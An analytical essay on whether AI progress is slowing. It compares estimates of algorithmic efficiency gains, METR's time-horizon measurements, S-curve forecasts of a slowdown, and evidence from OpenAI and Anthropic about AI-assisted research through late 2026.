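Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees that extra inference compute is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already do. But it points out that Ord had little data, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since those models, and that reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks it couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. The 10,000-fold figure describes OpenAI's early methods, so it is a poor basis for estimating when a stall would occur. Even if later methods needed only a hundredth as much compute, the same gain would still take a hundredfold increase.

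## Is algorithmic progress in AI slowing, and could we tell?

Probably nobody outside the AI companies can currently tell whether algorithmic progress is slowing. The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, but the data behind it could not reliably show whether that pace had dropped by half. There is also some evidence that better methods save more compute in larger training runs. If so, measured algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute growth did, even if researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate.

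### Ways to measure it

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old and new models and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 with 15 image classifiers. By 2019, matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took one forty-fourth of the original compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the answer depends on the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but they might never reach a hard one, in which case nearly all the progress is credited to better methods.

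Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results instead of retraining. They added time to the Chinchilla equation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-u(t-t_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-v(t-t_0)}$$

Better methods shrink both error terms as the date t advances, as if the model had more parameters N and more training tokens D. Effective model size doubles every 0.693α/u years and effective data every 0.693β/v years. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed to reach a given loss would halve every eight months.

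Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from benchmark scores, which cover more than predicting text. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then assumed that:

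$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + q$$

Here k is the effect of extra compute and q is the quality of a model's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared the same methods. For every other model, q is the capability that its compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But only three model families had enough data to estimate k, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The newest family implied a 20-fold yearly fall, while the other two implied 4-fold and 5-fold falls.

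Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied similar reasoning to the length of task that AI can complete in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They estimated that 1% more training compute lengthens this time horizon by about 0.45%. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a continuous rate of 1.19 a year, so effective compute must grow at a rate of 1.19/0.454, or 2.6. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it contributes 1.4 of that rate. The remaining 1.2 must come from better methods, which would have to improve about 3.4-fold a year. Their own data gave 3.5-fold.

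*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the simplest method. For each benchmark score he studied, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 57-fold in an average that gave more weight to the better-documented scores.

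| Source | Data | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores and three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 4.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons, 2019–2025, with Llama and Qwen families | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | 6.6 |
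| Scher | Benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 2 to 3 |

The last range is Scher's personal 80% interval for the true rate, centred on 20-fold.

### Which differences are errors?

Much of the gap between Scher's figure and the others arises because Scher's measures *catch-up progress*, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once someone has achieved it. Followers know the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation doesn't directly make the most capable model better, so compute needs could fall 16-fold a year for followers but threefold for leaders.

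The 2024 study covers only pre-training, whereas the three later ones include some gains from post-training. Reasoning models also shift some of their compute from training to use, so counting only training compute understates how much they need.

Agreement between estimates is also sometimes weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first comes from pre-training compute, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the prices customers pay to use models. These quantities needn't have fallen at the same speed.

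Other differences are plainly errors. In Scher's data, the yearly fall in compute needed ranged from 2-fold at one benchmark score to 30,000-fold at another, and some of the trend lines were based on only two models. The method relies on the model with the least compute, so one underestimate can determine a whole trend. Mistakes in the compute data pushed an early version of the result to about 200-fold. A critic suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute, caused the high numbers. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted this, but still thought the method overestimated progress because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on the questions themselves.

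Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a twentieth of its training compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, so their forecasts differed less than their methods. The date has now passed, but checking the predictions would require trustworthy compute figures for the newest models and scores on the benchmark index as it stood in 2025.

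A different weakness of the 2024 estimate is its assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of that estimate, concedes that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The essay's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

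### Savings that grow with compute

If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, methods would have become a million times as efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In its essay, Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs look. It suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and that some methods save more compute at larger scales.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the source of algorithmic gains. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Nearly all later ones are Transformers, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once.

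Gundlach and colleagues took a very small Transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. None of the replacements doubled the compute needed. An older way of encoding the position of each word raised it by a factor of 1.44, for example, and an older activation function raised it by a factor of 1.17.

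The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects, including the switch from LSTMs, predicted a total factor of 21.7, but a modern Transformer beat an LSTM by a factor of only 7.9. Removing one part exaggerates its contribution, which Gundlach and colleagues compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total came to about 76, compared with the roughly 22,000 implied by the 2024 estimate over about a decade.

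They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. The compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer therefore grows faster than the Transformer's own compute C:

$$\text{saving} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving from using Transformers instead of LSTMs by about 2.4. In the experiments, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer without most of its post-2017 improvements had almost the same scaling exponent as a modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

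The table gives Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The savings multiply together, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Change in methods | Saving in compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
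| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Over the whole period this is about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88% of it, and both save more at larger scales.

The extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The yearly gain would still be between 1.8- and 2.6-fold, so it is less uncertain than the total. Better tuning might also have helped the larger LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. And scale can't explain everything, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily.

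### Why slower compute growth would look like fewer ideas

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers only trained larger versions of the same Transformer, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year. (The rounded exponents above give slightly more.) Their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer wouldn't rise at all. The table extends the 63% figure to slower growth in compute.

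| Yearly growth in compute | Efficiency gain measured against LSTMs | Halving time (months) | Gain measured against Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 63% a year | 17 | none |
| 2-fold | 27% a year | 35 | none |
| No growth | none | never | none |

An analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline would see the halving time double when compute growth slowed, and might conclude that researchers were running out of ideas. But in this example there were no new ideas even before the slowdown, and the apparent progress came from using more compute. Comparing methods at a fixed amount of compute would avoid this mistake, but estimates from published models usually can't do that because newer models tend to be both larger and better designed.

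Slower compute growth could also cause a real slowdown in research, because developers need compute for the experiments that test new ideas. Whitfill and colleagues assume that these experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. If human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year, are included as an input, the drop is about 45% instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's own forecasts of its spending, they projected that AI would succeed at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. In their main model, they assume that AI researchers cannot make up for scarce compute.

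A decline in algorithms' share of AI progress is a weaker reason to suspect a slowdown. The 2024 study found that, relative to compute, algorithms contributed less to progress in later years than in earlier ones. It suggests that this is mainly because compute budgets grew so fast, and it found no clear drop in the pace of algorithmic progress itself.

### Could the data reveal a halved pace?

A halving time of 16 months lies just outside the 2024 study's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which assumes the preferred equation is right. Across the ten best versions of the equation, the interval is 1.5 to 17.6 months, which includes 16. A later recalculation with updated data, quoted by Epoch AI, gives gains of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, equivalent to halving times of 2 to about 20 months.

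These intervals describe the average pace over the whole period, and a change within the period is harder to detect. The 2024 interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 halvings a year. Splitting the record in the middle leaves each half with half as many models over half as many years. If the models are evenly spread, the difference between the two rates has about four times the standard error of the overall rate, or 1.2 to 1.9 halvings a year. A slowdown from an 8-month to a 16-month halving time is a drop of only 0.75 halvings a year, about half that standard error. Detecting it at two standard errors would take 10 to 25 times as many models. More models would help here, whereas the random-walk formula for other technologies requires more years.

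Ho and colleagues' attempts to split the data show the problem. When they left out Transformers, which removed nearly half the models, their interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they couldn't rule out that methods had got worse. They also tested for a one-time change at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate showed faster progress after each date, but only 2017 showed a large difference, and they describe the test as too weak to exclude smaller changes.

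Benchmarks may give quicker warnings but also more false ones. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone*, a test could detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the test caught them all, only about 40% of its warnings would be correct. The same noise would affect a test for slowdowns.

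### The NanoGPT speedrun

One public series, the NanoGPT speedrun, has very little noise. The researcher Keller Jordan started it in 2024. Contestants train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target, the text and the hardware stay the same, and contestants have to repeat their runs to show that they didn't get lucky.

The contest's record log shows a sharp slowdown. The best time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under 3 in January 2025, halving about every two months. It then fell to about 2.3 minutes by November 2025, a rate that would halve it roughly every two years. Later contestants generally found smaller improvements and needed more code to make them, so marginal returns fell too.

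This does not show that AI research in general is slowing. Some of the early records came from adding techniques that other developers already used, and those were bound to run out. The contest also measures time instead of compute, so it rewards tricks that keep the chips busier without reducing the number of operations.

The contest's biggest limitation is the small size of its model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the most valuable methods may save little at that size, and some could even make the model worse, so the contest would miss them. Researchers at a company face the same difficulty when they choose which ideas to try in an expensive training run.

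### Do researchers get less for their effort?

Algorithm research in general has slowed before. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) grouped algorithms into families that each solve one kind of problem. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those they already had. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as theory allows, or because the easy improvements were gone.

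Analysts summarise the returns to AI software research with a number r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, the published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

In the research-effort equation used for chips and crops, r is 1/b, where b measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves. An r of 0.95 makes b about 1.05, so by this estimate AI research gets harder faster than chip research (b = 0.2) but much more slowly than corn breeding (b = 7.2). If research effort stopped growing, an 8-month halving time would lengthen to 16 months in about a year, but the published data would be far too noisy to show the change.

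AI systems could keep research effort growing by doing some of the work themselves. The table shows how far algorithmic efficiency could rise before its growth rate halved, assuming that r = 0.95 and that every doubling of efficiency also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. The middle row also assumes that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute the rest, an estimate cited by Whitfill and colleagues.

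| Research effort | Rise in efficiency before its growth rate halves |
|---|---|
| Fixed researchers and experiments | about 2-fold |
| Growing AI labour, fixed compute for experiments | about 6-fold |
| Growing AI labour that needs no extra experiments | about 500,000-fold |

AI labour would therefore offset the falling returns almost completely if progress depended only on labour, but much less if it also required more experiments. If r were above 1 and no extra experiments were needed, progress would keep accelerating, a scenario forecasters call a *software intelligence explosion*.

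Errors in the estimates of algorithmic progress carry over to the estimates of r. Most estimates of r assume that compute needs fall threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, r roughly doubles. But if much of the measured progress came from training larger Transformers, research effort contributed less and the estimates of r are too high. Epoch AI's essay argues that these corrections make an explosion less likely on balance, but doesn't rule it out. It suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute.

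## How have recent claims that AI progress is slowing fared?

Recent claims that AI progress is slowing have fared badly so far. Reports of a slowdown in late 2024 came just before a period of unusually fast progress, and new measurements contradicted a February 2026 S-curve within weeks of its publication. But the best-known measure of progress was nearing its limit at about the same time, so a slowdown that began in late 2026 would be hard to see.

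### Smaller gains from larger models

In late 2024, news reports claimed that AI companies were getting smaller improvements from larger models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) report in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that many researchers thought capabilities were levelling off. But Epoch AI later found that its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose faster after April 2024 than before.

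The other main record comes from METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that reported the seven-month doubling time for task length. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks to estimate their time horizons, usually defined as the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time. The longest horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR published the trend in March 2025, according to METR's Thomas Kwa in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4.

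The reports may have been right about pre-training, but anyone who took them as a forecast for AI as a whole overlooked another way developers had found to improve models. OpenAI was already selling the first reasoning model, o1-preview, which it had released in September 2024.

### An inflection point in June 2025?

Ge and colleagues argued that absolute gains in time horizon had already peaked. They took METR's figures for 15 models, each among the best when it came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They then fitted an S-curve:

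$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)}}$$

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Ge and colleagues chose the constants that gave the smallest average squared error in h, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried fitting an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future.

The way they measured error matters a great deal. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Squared errors in minutes give most of the weight to models with long horizons, as two hypothetical misses show:

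| True horizon | Horizon on the fitted curve | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (about GPT-4's level) | 8 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| 160 minutes | 200 minutes | 1,600 | 0.1 |

Missing the newer model by a quarter counts 100 times as much as missing GPT-4 by a factor of two if the error is measured in minutes, but only a tenth as much if it is measured in doublings. Fitting in minutes therefore makes the curve's shape depend mostly on the last few models and very little on the years of exponential growth before them. A short stretch of any smooth curve looks nearly straight, and so does the middle of an S-curve, so this method can easily put the inflection point among the newest models.

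By this measure, the S-curve fit better, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But a single 71-minute miss on the newest model would be enough to produce the exponential's entire 18-minute error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the two curves were fitted to minimise different errors.

Their second model has one S-curve for base ability, b, and another for reasoning ability, r:

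$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d) \, \bigl(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\bigr)$$

The reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Because the two abilities multiply, progress can look exponential as long as one starts rising quickly when the other levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with several evenly spaced S-curves. Growth slows as each curve flattens, and it ends after the last one passes its inflection point. In the fitted model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. Horizons then level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs.

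The data give little support for this split. Nearly every model on the list released after October 2024 can reason, so the data barely show how base ability has changed since then. Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves for the two abilities. That version could have matched METR's single exponential by setting the reasoning term to zero, yet its average squared error was eight times as large because they fitted it to success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The error scores are therefore poor evidence for either shape.

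The single S-curve looked wrong almost at once. It placed the inflection point, where a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, in June 2025. METR's figures imply that the longest horizon at that time was around an hour and a half, which would put the ceiling at roughly three hours. METR had already estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so a three-hour ceiling was still possible.

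Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, so even the lower end was well above the ceiling. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

The two-curve model is harder to reject, because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before levelling off. METR added the last model to its original chart in May. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models did worse on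 tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. These results show that the models' judgement is weak, but they don't show that progress is slowing, because that judgement could still be improving quickly.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They didn't claim to offer a firm forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The abstract of a later version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the caveat about forecasting, but the title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is much firmer.

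Cotra, who trusted the exponential trend, also guessed too low. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. A month later, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

### How much longer should a trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the essayist Scott Alexander lists forecasts that wrongly predicted a trend would flatten, starting with the S-curve paper. The list also includes the United Nations' projections of falling birth rates and a series of forecasts that solar power installations would soon level off. He accepts that all exponential growth ends, but points out that it needn't end at the moment someone analyses it.

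Alexander argues that people who understand what drives a trend should use that knowledge. Everyone else should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb called *Lindy's law*. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is:

$$P = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and there is an even chance that it lasts at least another seven. (He describes the seven years as an average, but under this formula they are the median, and the average is infinite.)

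The answer depends heavily on which trend one has in mind:

| Trend | Start | Even chance of lasting until | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 2028 | 50% |
| Scaling of language models | 2019 | 2033 | 22% |
| Deep learning since AlexNet | 2012 | 2040 | 13% |

The rule is hard to test against history because, if applied every year, it would be too pessimistic in the first half of every trend and too optimistic in the second. In 1980, after 30 years of falling drug approvals per research dollar, the rule would have given a 50% chance that the fall would end by 2010, and it ended that year. In 1958, after about 29 years of growth in airliner speeds, the rule would have given only a 6% chance that growth would end within two years, but it ended immediately.

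Alexander's 22% figure may be too high. In AI Impacts' survey of technologies, periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If such periods end at random, about 10% of those under way would end in any two years. But most of the technologies surveyed were physical machines, which may be a poor guide to software.

Alexander thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have predicted where the air speed record would stop, but this example is less encouraging than he suggests. In the 1960s, well-informed people still expected supersonic airliners to carry much of the world's long-distance traffic.

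### How measurement can create or hide a slowdown

Until METR's November 2026 update, none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But in February, Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Once models can do nearly every task in the suite, METR can report only a minimum horizon, and a chart of minimums could look flat however fast the models improved.

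Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. METR's Alexander Barry examined several of them in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The last column converts his figures into months of progress, assuming horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace.

| Change in the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
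| Correcting a mistake in the fitting method | up to 20% lower | 1.3 |
| Using other reasonable success curves | up to 35% lower | 2.5 |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes) | 3 |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | 2 (0 to 5) |

Errors of this size barely affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, but they can easily change the apparent pace of a single year. If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. If the last reading is half the true value, they seem to grow only fourfold, and the doubling time appears to lengthen from four months to six, the same 50% increase that counted as a sign of a stall in chips, aircraft and crops. METR's confidence intervals usually extend by at least a factor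 of two in each direction.

An acceleration is just as hard to establish. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks. If staff estimates of those times are consistently too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Barry also found that a model's score could fall if it stopped failing easy tasks. When he altered Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because METR fits a smooth curve of success against task length, and a few failures on very easy tasks make that curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks.

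Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models' ability grew steadily, their progress in task length would seem to speed up in that range and slow down afterwards.

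Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of ability, plotted directly and rescaled to METR's units, almost matched METR's published horizons. They worry more about longer tasks, where difficulty could again rise unusually slowly or quickly with task length. If it rose quickly, progress would appear to slow even if ability kept growing at its usual rate.

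Very long tasks could also hide a slowdown. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much longer projects by dividing them up too. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without much improvement in its underlying ability.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI has done less well on real research work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October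 2026 than forecasters had expected.

The gap in level is partly due to METR's definition, which uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need. An expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. The claim that growth is slower is more relevant here, and it depends on the success rate chosen.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports success rates for two groups of tasks. The horizons in the table are estimates based on those rates and on the assumption that success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses.

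| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as in METR's recent data, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% row is very rough because it comes from extending the curve far below two hours, and its match with Naam's 16 minutes may be luck. Still, an optimist and a pessimist could both read the same data correctly and disagree about whether progress is slowing.

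The mix of tasks may also have changed. The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October. If researchers give better agents harder work, success rates will understate how much the agents have improved.

Evidence from Anthropic points to faster progress. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI's help with research.

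That explanation is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Naam notes that Anthropic started from behind, so part of its speed came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

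Outsiders might not have noticed the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks that including the company's internal models rules this out.

### The scores

The ten-year limit used for other technologies has years to run, so the table judges only whether progress slowed as each claim implied.

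| Claim | Date | Later evidence | Verdict by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models bring smaller gains, so AI progress is slowing | Late 2024 | Horizons grew sixfold in nine months of 2025 | Wrong about overall progress |
| Horizons passed an inflection point in June 2025 (single S-curve) | February 2026 | A 12-hour horizon, four times the implied ceiling | Wrong |
| Horizons will level off after mid-2026 (two S-curves) | February 2026 | Continued growth on checkable tasks | Too early to score |
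| Horizons on real tasks are growing more slowly than forecast | November 2026 | None yet | Too early to score |

### Slower compute growth and deliberate pauses

AI progress may still slow as growth in compute slows. In a projection by Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's compute grows at a similar pace to the past until about 2028 and then more slowly. This delays 50% success on month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033, and 80% success by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

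The 2033 date for month-long tasks already looks too late. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. AI would reach that length in spring 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or in spring 2027 at one every four months. Both dates fall at about the time compute growth is due to slow, or earlier. The projected delays for 80% success and for longer tasks could still be right.

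METR's report on Anthropic also raises doubts about the model behind the projection, in which horizons grow in proportion to compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Faster growth in the compute used for experiments might have, which would fit the model. If the cause was AI doing more of the research, the model would not account for it, because it assumes that labour doesn't limit progress.

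Companies could also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. The next table shows how a pause would affect progress measured over a single year, assuming that horizons otherwise double every four months and that progress stops completely during the pause.

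| Length of pause | Growth over the year | Apparent doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8-fold | 4 |
| Two weeks | 7.4-fold | 4.2 |
| Three months | 4.8-fold | 5.3 |
| Four months | 4-fold | 6 |
| Six months | 2.8-fold | 8 |

A two-week pause would go unnoticed, but a four-month pause would lengthen the doubling time by half, enough to count as a sign of a stall. Growth would then return to its old rate, four months behind the earlier trend. Researchers who kept working on better methods during the pause might make up some of the delay.

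If companies kept training models but held back releases, the public record would flatten and then jump, even though progress inside the companies continued. METR can also add gaps because it sometimes skips a model or measures it late, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Dating each model by when it finished training instead of when it was released would remove many of these false plateaus. Anthropic let METR publish approximate dates for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, but outsiders rarely get that information.
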